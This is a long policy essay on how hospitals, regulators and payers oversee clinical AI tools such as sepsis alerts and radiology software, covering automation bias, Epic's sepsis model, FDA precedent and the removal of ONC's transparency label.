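Experience partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

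Suppose software gives the wrong rating for 100 of 1,000 mammograms. If very experienced radiologists judged these as accurately as the other 900, they would correct about 82 and miss 18. At the rates in the experiment, they would miss about 55, and inexperienced radiologists would miss about 80. A second check removes most errors only if it is independent of the first, and the radiologists in the experiment had already seen the rating they were checking. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice, because the AI product was fictitious.

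People may do better if they commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. In the study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-rays before they saw the AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points. Wrong feedback lowered it by only 4.8 points overall, but by 9.6 among students. The tasks in these studies differ too much for a firm comparison, but mock jurors were also more lenient toward radiologists who read the images first.

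Nurses and doctors who see many false sepsis alerts may learn to dismiss correct ones, whereas these experiments mostly test whether people follow wrong advice. The experiments also do not cover septic patients who trigger no alert, because clinicians then have no recommendation to review.

### Should safety depend on a clinician in the loop?

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), published in the BMJ in May, argues against relying on clinicians to review AI outputs. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend such review. The paper describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. Accepting the tool's answer could lead to a needless biopsy, while overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and facing possible liability if the tool was right.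 Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this makes busy clinicians the final guarantors of systems whose workings they cannot see, and shifts responsibility from developers to doctors. A Lancet viewpoint from June, summarised in HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), similarly calls such oversight "symbolic rather than substantive".

Michigan Law summarises the view of Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, that clinicians are often unavailable to check AI, ineffective at it, or both. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he wants regulators to test how software performs with minimal help from clinicians, and experts to audit random samples once it is in use. Utah plans something similar for the last phase of its renewals trial. Until his proposals are adopted, Price would give clinicians narrow, clearly defined checking duties,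 with training and support.

Some people in the device industry agree with part of this criticism. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, by Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises manufacturers, says companies use the clinician as a "crutch" to move risk from their products to their users. It urges companies to gather enough evidence for clinicians to rely on the output directly. Oxipit, a Hardian client, sells software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself, while people audit a sample. Hardian could profit from helping companies make bolder claims, but its admission about how companies avoid risk is more credible because it concerns Hardian's own customers.

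In a survey reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians said they should have final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. The survey doesn't show that their review works. Researchers at Duke and Erasmus MC in the Netherlands have a better answer to the BMJ argument. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, they think review can protect patients if clinicians have knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Dina Sarro, the Duke nurse who could not explain to doctors why Sepsis Watch had flagged a patient, lacked that knowledge. But all four conditions cost money, and a hospital that buys software to save staff time has little reason to spend that time checking it.

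Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) would ask how a human and an AI can make decisions safely as a team, instead of how to insert a human to make the AI's decisions safe. For the thyroid nodule, this might mean having the endocrinologist record a judgement before the tool shows its result.

Others would remove clinicians from some decisions. EMARKETER reports that the investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel argue that AI alone could outperform both physicians and physicians using AI. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) agrees that AI has done this on complex reasoning tasks, but notes that such tasks do not cover the breadth of clinical practice. With sepsis, for example, somebody still has to examine the patient, draw blood and give the antibiotics, so AI cannot yet replace the clinician entirely.

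The value of a clinician's review depends on the kind of mistake. Hart could see a dialysis catheter that the alert had not taken into account. But when discussing the Jabbour experiment, Jenna Wiens gave the example of a model that rates women's risk of heart failure too low because it learned from records in which doctors often missed the condition in women. A doctor who sees one woman with a low score has no reason to suspect an error. To find it, someone has to compare the scores of thousands of women and men with what happened to them, a job that vendors leave to hospitals.

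### Which hospitals test their models?

The best-known estimate comes from Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues, who analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that 65% used predictive models. Only 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. The rates rose the following year. The federal health technology office, ONC, gives these figures for 2024, as the share of hospitals with predictive AI that had tested all or most of their models on local data:

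| | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals using predictive AI | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of hospital systems | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent hospitals | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access hospitals (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Customers of the leading records vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customers of other vendors | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Independent hospitals test least, but they also use predictive AI less. In 2024, 37% of them used it, compared with 86% of system members. The share of hospitals that used predictive AI without reporting that they had tested most of it for accuracy was therefore similar in both groups, at about 21.8% of independent hospitals and 20.6% of system members. Roughly seven in ten American hospitals belong to a system, so most of the hospitals in this position are system members, and a shortage of staff at small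 hospitals can't be the whole explanation.

In 2024, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" when asked whether they had tested their models for accuracy, while 82% had tested at least some and about 3% said they had tested none. The survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology, so if that person doesn't know, a ward nurse is unlikely to. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that the share of hospitals unsure who had built their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. This increase may partly reflect how hospitals filled in the form.

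Three-quarters of hospitals told ONC that more than one group or person was accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers can bring different expertise to a model, but each may assume that another has tested it.

The true rate of thorough testing is probably lower than these figures suggest. Only about half of hospitals responded, and they reported on their own testing. A hospital could count either a 24-week silent trial or a quick look at a few dozen records as an evaluation.

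Small hospitals may lack the patients, as well as the data scientists, to test an alert well. Suppose a hospital has 30 sepsis cases in a year and its alert catches 18 of them. The estimated sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 75%, so the hospital can't tell whether the alert is poor or fairly good. Nong says rural and other poorly funded hospitals often buy models designed for patients who may be very different from their own. Local testing is therefore especially important at these hospitals, even though it is less likely to give them an informative result.

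Hospitals also have a growing amount of AI to test. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that hospitals using AI in 2025 used it in an average of 9.4 of the 16 roles the survey listed. Few hospitals could run a silent trial as thorough as Mass General Brigham's for every role.

### Who could have withdrawn version 1?

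Testing protects patients only if somebody acts on the result. Wong and colleagues report that, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 of its sepsis model by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. That was four years after the Michigan study and three years after Epic released version 2.

When the researchers set both versions to catch 60% of septic patients, the PPV was 7% to 14% for version 1 and 13% to 26% for version 2. Staff using version 1 would have to assess roughly twice as many patients to find the same number with sepsis. Still, some hospitals had reasonable grounds for keeping it. At its best site, version 1 ranked patients slightly better than version 2 did at Michigan, and its alerts sped up treatment in the MetroHealth trial.

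Epic, the hospitals and the FDA each had some power to end this use. Wong and colleagues report the count but do not explain it, so the reasons suggested here are inferences.

Epic could have announced a date to end support for version 1. But some hospitals may not have had the staff to train version 2 on their own patients by then, and they would have had to choose between using version 2 without that training and having no alert.

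Each hospital could have switched the alert off, but one that had never tested it would not know how badly it performed. Switching off a safety tool is also harder to defend than leaving it on, because if a patient then dies of undetected sepsis, the family's lawyer will ask why the hospital removed the alert. Hospitals also come to depend on such tools. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently side by side, but couldn't because the four health systems relied on the alerts for patient care.

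The FDA considers sepsis alerts devices, so it could have pressed Epic to apply for authorisation or stop selling the model. It may have hesitated because doing so would have affected hundreds of hospitals at once. The monitoring duties it wrote for sepsis software in 2024 have in practice applied only to the makers of authorised products.

Clinicians and courts had less power. Some staff complained, but when nurses learn to ignore a bad alert, fixing it becomes less urgent for the hospital. A court could have acted only if a patient had a provable injury, and even then the hospital could have argued that it followed customary practice.

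### The nearest human takes the blame

If an alert that nobody withdrew contributes to a death, the investigation will probably start with whoever was at the bedside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who also studied Sepsis Watch with Watkins, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest to a system's failure takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

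One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The pilots received much of the blame, and they did make serious mistakes, but they had to take over in an emergency with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude because the autopilot usually did it.

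A nurse could end up in the same position after trusting a low score for a septic patient whose blood count was late. If the patient dies, the record shows that the nurse did not call a doctor, but it may not show that the laboratory was slow, that the manufacturer let the model score patients with missing results, or that the hospital never tested for this. Hughes, Iacovides and colleagues raise this risk in discussing clinicians' liability for AI. Contracts can make it worse, as the software licence did in *Sampson*.

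Doctors' organisations are preparing their members for this. *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?* (Rattan, 2025) describes a framework from Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors. The framework includes a guide to documenting decisions made with AI. Good notes could show that a doctor thought about an alert before dismissing it, but they take time, which Toro-Tobon says clinicians lack.

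Elish's idea explains how the wrong person can be blamed, but it can't show that this has happened in a particular case. A doctor who closes a correct alert after four seconds without seeing the patient may deserve much of the blame. The kind of blame also matters, because an employer often pays the damages when a nurse is negligent, but only the nurse can lose a nursing licence.

### Where patients have a say

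Patients bear the consequences of every failure described here, but they have little part in the checks. ONC's survey listed executives, committees, department heads and IT staff as possible answers to who was accountable for evaluating models, but not patients. Wong and colleagues did not need patients' consent, which is normal for low-risk research on existing records. Patients in hospital usually can't see their sepsis score or refuse to have one.

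Patients have more influence elsewhere. Sepsis Alliance has campaigned to keep SEP-1, and bereaved families have sued chatbot companies, forcing them to answer for their designs. But campaigns concern national policy, and lawsuits come after the harm. Someone who distrusts a health chatbot can close it, and patients in Utah choose whether to ask the software for a renewal.

Individual consent would probably not help much with sepsis alerts, because a feverish patient in an emergency department is in no state to weigh positive predictive values. Patients could contribute more to the choice of p, the chance of sepsis at which staff would assess someone. Patients undergo the needless blood tests and die of the missed sepsis, so they have at least as much reason as staff to care where p is set. A hospital could put two or three former sepsis patients on the committee that sets it. They would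 need someone to explain the numbers, as do many of the clinicians and executives already on such committees.

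## How does an evaluation standard get settled?

A committee can settle p for its own hospital, but the hospital across town may choose another value, and a vendor may report its results against a definition of sepsis that neither hospital uses. A shared standard needs something that makes people follow it even if they argued for a different one. In American health care, standards have gained that force in at least six ways:

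| Route | Who takes part | What makes the standard binding |
|---|---|---|
| Professional consensus | Researchers, statisticians, clinicians, journal editors | Journals can refuse papers that ignore it |
| Precedent | The FDA and the first company to win authorisation | Later applicants must measure up to the first device |
| Payment | Medicare, manufacturers, people who comment on its rules | Hospitals earn more if they comply |
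| Accreditation | Accrediting bodies, hospitals, technology companies | Hospitals need to stay accredited |
| Federal certification | A federal agency, vendors, people who comment on its rules | Hospitals need certified record software |
| Default | The vendor | Nobody changes the setting |

Most of these can end a dispute without persuading the losing side.

### Agreeing on what to disclose

Researchers agree most widely on reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a published study should disclose. Three of them cover successive stages in testing a tool such as a sepsis alert. TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers studies that build or test a prediction model, DECIDE-AI (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) covers the first small studies in live care, and CONSORT-AI (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) covers randomised trials.

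All three groups used a Delphi process, in which participants rate proposed items anonymously, see how others rated them, and rate them again before a smaller group meets to decide on them. For CONSORT-AI, 103 people took part in the survey and 31 in the meeting, which added 14 items to the existing checklist for trials. Under the new items, for example, researchers should name the version of the algorithm they tested and explain how staff and software worked together.

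TRIPOD+AI did not exist in 2021, but it would have helped in the dispute over Epic's model. Both Epic and the Michigan team would have had to state how and when they decided that a patient had sepsis, and why they chose that definition. Hospitals could then have seen from the start that Epic dated sepsis to the moment a clinician acted. But neither side would have had to change its figures, because none of the three guidelines sets a pass mark. A study can report an AUROC of 0.53 and still comply fully. The lack of a pass mark is probably one reason so many people with different views could agree on the guidelines.

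Researchers follow reporting guidelines unevenly. Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) checked 152 studies of machine-learning prediction models against the original TRIPOD checklist and found that the typical study reported only 39% of the items. Martindale and colleagues (2024) found that the typical report of an AI trial covered 90% of the CONSORT-AI items, although only three of the 52 journals explicitly endorsed or required the guideline. The trial reports often left out the algorithm's version, and without it a result for Epic's model would be almost impossible to interpret. The guidelines also apply only to published research. Epic's performance documents for version 1 were confidential, so no journal editor could have asked for missing details.

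### Copying the first device

The FDA's 2024 order for the Sepsis ImmunoScore has more force, because every later device in the class must meet its requirements. The FDA issues such orders after reviewing one company's application, with no public comment period beforehand, so nurses who would answer the alerts and companies with rival products had no formal say in setting them.

The order gives manufacturers some freedom in how they decide who had sepsis, as long as they justify the method. In practice, the safest choice is to copy the method the FDA accepted last time. Prenosis relied on physicians who reviewed patients' records, and Bayesian Health mostly did the same. A third company would take a risk by using billing codes or the Adult Sepsis Event. If it also relies on physician review, that method will have become the standard without anyone showing that it is better than the alternatives.

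Precedent can also lower a standard. Bayesian's device reached 79.4% sensitivity, short of its own 80% target, and a third company could now cite that figure as one the FDA has accepted. That company could also compare its device with Bayesian's instead of the ImmunoScore, and a fourth company could compare its device with the third's. Each step may be small, but the last device could differ greatly from the first. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced such chains for AI devices and found that more than a third descended from products that did not use AI. In radiology, the task the software performed often changed along the chain.

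### The fight over radiology AI

Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes radiology software, has tried to weaken this requirement. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* reports that the company considers the current process "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI". The FDA received the petition on 22 October 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The agency announced it in *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification* (2025), under docket number FDA-2025-P-5560, and accepted comments until 27 February 2026.

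The petition covered software that detects abnormalities on scans, helps diagnose them, or moves urgent scans up the queue. A manufacturer that had already cleared one such product could sell others without a new 510(k). In return, it would have to monitor each product after launch and sell only to sites that trained their staff and whose users were qualified to read the images unaided. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, Harrison.ai argued that companies limit what they offer American hospitals because of the present rules, and contrasted these rules with Europe's.

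Views did not divide neatly by profession. Scott Mahanty, a radiologist in private practice, supported the petition's direction in Rad AI's *Medical AI Is Already In Hospitals. Who Is Watching Its Safety?*, but only if it came "with teeth", including minimum contents for the monitoring plans and clear rules for dealing with falling performance. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that companies could sell entirely new kinds of product without review, although most imaging models had been trained only on past records. Chris Wood, head of the software company RevealDx, warned that many people had overlooked the diagnostic tools in the petition. RevealDx's chief medical officer, the radiologist Lauren Nicola, said those tools matter because doctors can check only some software's answers right away.

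The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, set out conditions for an exemption instead of taking a side. Its members worried that radiology practices, rather than manufacturers, would have to prove safety, though practices receive no dedicated payment for testing or monitoring software. Large institutions might absorb the cost, but small practices would have to trust the manufacturer. The public would also lose the summaries the FDA releases with each clearance, which are the main public source on how such products perform. The college wanted manufacturers and practices to take part in an independent national registry, such as its own, Assess-AI. The college would gain from such a rule, but a registry would also address its members' complaint, because a practice with few patients could compare its results with everyone else's.

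Sources differ on how much opposition the petition drew. In March, the consultancy Innolitics (2026) sorted 20 submissions into six in support, eight in support with conditions and six against. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that most of the more than 45 comments were opposed. Opposition may have been more common in the full docket than in the sample, or the larger count may include people who objected to the petition as written but would have accepted a stricter version.

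The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. In a 16-page response, it argued that one clearance does not show that a company can develop a different product well. Its best evidence came from its own files on one type of radiology software. Over several years, it had put on hold every application that it eventually cleared, for reasons that included flaws in the performance testing or its results. Many of these applicants already had clearance for similar software. This shows that experienced companies still submit inadequate evidence, but not how many of their products were unsafe.

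The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice a product's mistakes. If software marks a spot on a mammogram as suspicious, the radiologist often cannot tell whether the software is right without a biopsy. The agency was therefore unwilling to rely on users as a substitute for review. Three months earlier, it had loosened its guidance on decision-support software. The two decisions can be reconciled because Congress exempted some software that doctors can check for themselves, but not software that analyses medical images.

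The requirement for a 510(k) therefore remains. The FDA suggested that manufacturers use predetermined change control plans instead. These help companies improve an existing product, but do less for those that want to launch many new products quickly, as Harrison.ai proposed. The denial leaves open whether good monitoring could replace some testing before sale. Answering that would take evidence on how quickly monitoring finds a fault and how many patients the fault harms first.

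### What Medicare will pay extra for

On 2 September 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that its cleared sepsis device had qualified for Medicare's New Technology Add-on Payment. Medicare normally pays a hospital a fixed amount for each stay, based mainly on the patient's diagnosis and treatment, so a hospital that buys a new device bears the whole cost. The add-on temporarily covers part of it. For most technologies, Medicare pays the smaller of two amounts:

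add-on = 65% × cost of the technology for that patient

or

add-on = 65% × (cost of the whole stay − normal payment)

Suppose a stay costs the hospital $30,000, the normal payment is $28,000, and the software costs $500 per patient. The first amount is $325 and the second is $1,300, so the hospital gets $325 and pays the other $175 itself. If the stay had cost less than $28,000, the hospital would get nothing extra. The payment therefore lowers the hospital's cost of using the software but doesn't make it a profit. Hospitals that already have Epic's model don't pay separately for it, so some may still prefer it.

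Medicare relies partly on the FDA's judgement. A device generally needs FDA authorisation by 1 May to qualify for the payment year that starts in October, and the FDA cleared Bayesian's device on 30 April. Epic's model, which the FDA has not authorised, could not qualify. Similarly, according to the American College of Radiology, the American Medical Association grants its main type of billing code for doctors only if the devices involved have any FDA clearance they need. An agency or association that relies on the FDA's decision is also limited by what the FDA assessed. In Bayesian's case, the FDA had not considered whether the device reduces deaths.

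Medicare does have a test closer to the clinicians' own. To qualify for the payment, a new technology normally has to offer a substantial clinical improvement over existing care. But Medicare has let devices that the FDA designates as breakthroughs qualify without showing this. A hospital should therefore find out which route a product took before treating the payment as evidence that patients do better.

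A payer can make people follow a standard they remain unconvinced by, as CMS did when it tied hospital payments to SEP-1 despite years of objections from medical societies. The add-on payment for sepsis software puts less pressure on hospitals, since they face no penalty for ignoring it.

### Accreditation, and who writes the rules

Hospitals find it harder to ignore the Joint Commission, the country's largest hospital accreditor. Medicare accepts its accreditation as proof that a hospital meets the conditions for payment, although a hospital can use another accreditor or a state inspection instead. In June 2025, the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians, through which it aimed to reach more than 80% of American healthcare organisations.

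The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued guidance in September 2025. Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use* (2025) describes seven elements of responsible use, including governance, monitoring, checks for risk and bias, and staff training. The guidance is voluntary, though according to National Law Review it will probably influence future accreditation. In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a certification for hospitals that follow such practices, and CHAI released playbooks to help them do so, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.

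The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman explains that the certification assesses organisations, not individual AI products. A hospital could therefore earn it while still running version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, as long as it had a sound process for reviewing its software. The certification thus avoids the dispute over how good a sepsis alert must be. It is also nearly the opposite of what Nicholson Price wants. The Regulatory Review reports that he has urged both CHAI and the FDA to test the software itself.

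CHAI's earlier plan was to test products. In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), Nigam Shah of Stanford, John Halamka and colleagues proposed laboratories that would evaluate models on data from many hospitals. A small hospital with 30 sepsis cases a year could then rely on a test that used thousands. The group also included Suchi Saria of Bayesian Health, CHAI's Brian Anderson and officials from the FDA and ONC.

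Critics objected to this mixture because large hospitals and technology companies would help write the tests, large hospitals might run the laboratories, and some of these organizations would also be selling AI. A start-up might have to pay a competitor to examine its product. Republican members of Congress warned federal officials about such conflicts of interest in 2024, and health officials in the Trump administration later made similar criticisms of CHAI.

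The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) replies that anyone can join, and it has nearly 3,000 member organisations, including health systems, patient groups and start-ups. Its draft rules for the laboratories also called for disclosure of conflicts of interest. Open membership means CHAI is not a closed club, but large organisations could still have more influence, because 3,000 members cannot all draft a document and the large ones can spare more staff to do it. Publishing who wrote each test and letting outsiders rerun it would better address that worry. The critics also face a difficulty, because excluding everyone who builds or buys medical AI would exclude most of the people who know how to test it.

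Without the laboratories, small hospitals still lack an affordable source of evidence. Brenton Hill, CHAI's head of operations, told Rad AI that faster innovation requires "safety nets that work for small hospitals". In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, Hughes (2026) reports that in December 2026 Anderson saw the lack of proof that the tools work as a bigger obstacle than policy. Anderson now hopes that state trials like Utah's can supply some of that proof.

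### A federal label that lasted two years

For a short time, small hospitals could at least demand to see a vendor's own evidence. ONC, the federal health technology office, certifies the record software that hospitals need to take part in certain Medicare programmes. In December 2023, it issued a rule known as HTI-1, which its parent department, HHS (2023), called the first of its kind. Certified software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals, so a rule for vendors affected nearly all hospitals.

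From January 2025, a vendor whose certified software included a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to manage the tool's risks and give users 31 pieces of information about it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists among these the tool's intended use, uses outside its scope, the data behind it, its accuracy and fairness in tests, and a schedule for rechecking it. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach*, ONC wanted healthcare providers to use the information, which people compared to a nutrition label, to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

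The label would have addressed one of the complaints against Epic in 2021, since customers would have had a right to the model's performance figures in a standard form. But like the reporting guidelines, the rule set no pass mark. Vendors had to report results from outside tests only if they existed, so a model that nobody else had tested could carry a complete label.

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the label. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The proposal would also have removed 34 of the 60 certification requirements. Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) reports that ONC kept many of these and removed 14 in the final rule of October 2026. But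 ONC still removed the label and the duty to manage risks, effective 28 December 2026.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives ONC's reasons for removing the label: clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. A large majority of comments on the label opposed removing it. Some commenters argued that it was meant less for clinicians than for the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, broadly welcomed the final rule, though its statement did not mention the label.

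ONC was probably right about clinicians, but the commenters' point is stronger, because a hospital's data scientists could use the label to decide what to test in a silent trial. ONC's reliance on the FDA also leaves a gap, since hospitals use Epic's model and other decision-support tools without FDA authorisation. Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small hospital has little power to insist on it.

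The proposal to remove the label and the notice of Harrison.ai's petition both appeared in the Federal Register on 29 December 2025. Most commenters opposed both, but the FDA kept its review requirement and ONC dropped the label. Neither agency has to follow the majority. The outcomes may differ because the FDA could grant an exemption only if it found that review was unnecessary to assure safety, while ONC was cutting back a certification programme that it describes as voluntary and wants to run with as little burden as possible.

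### Settings that nobody chose

A hospital without its own label or test will probably use the settings its vendor suggests. These settings reflect judgements that other people have argued over for years. For example, Epic chose Sepsis-3 without having to persuade CMS or the CDC, which prefer other definitions, and that choice shapes the alerts at hundreds of hospitals that use version 2.

A threshold also contains a judgement about how many false alarms a true one is worth. By the net benefit formula, alerts do more good than harm only if

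true alerts > false alerts × p/(1 − p)

which is the same as saying that p must be lower than the alerts' PPV. At Michigan, version 1 had a PPV of 12% at a threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended. The alerts were therefore worth having only for staff who would assess a patient at a chance of sepsis below 12%. A hospital that accepted this threshold without discussion had in effect accepted that view.

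Vendors can fairly answer that software needs some initial setting and that hospitals may change it. A suggested threshold drawn from many hospitals may also be better than a guess by one with few sepsis patients. But a default can prevent a disagreement from coming up, because doctors who would have argued over the threshold in a meeting may never learn that somebody had to choose it. A vendor could reduce this risk with little effort by requiring the hospital to enter its own threshold before the alert will run, and by showing an estimate of how many alerts each choice would produce.

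### Where Abbott's settlements fit

Abbott's forms of settlement describe some of these arrangements well. Reporting guidelines are close to intellectual jurisdiction, since specialists in research methods define a proper report and other people do the studies. Joint Commission certification resembles a division of labour, in which the accreditor judges the hospital's committee and the committee judges the software. The three sepsis definitions coexist partly through something like client differentiation, because researchers, Medicare and public health officials each use a different one. This arrangement stops working when a hospital wants one alert to serve all three.

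Medicare fits Abbott's theory badly, because the theory treats the state mainly as a place where competing professions press their claims. Medicare is not a profession and doesn't claim to recognise sepsis better than a doctor, but it can change how doctors treat sepsis by changing what it pays for. Defaults fit even worse, because nobody makes or contests a claim, and clinicians may end up working to a vendor's definition without formally giving up any authority. The theory also does little to explain why the federal label disappeared, which happened because an agency changed its policy, not because one profession defeated another.

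Removing the label leaves work that somebody needs to do, and Abbott would expect professions to compete for it. Radiologists have started to. Their college recognises practices that use AI well, runs a registry that compares products' performance, and told the FDA in February 2026 that it was drafting standards for a future accreditation programme. No single college has as much reason to build a registry of sepsis alerts, because emergency doctors, intensive care specialists, ward nurses and pharmacists all treat sepsis. Hospitals also get no dedicated payment for testing the alerts.
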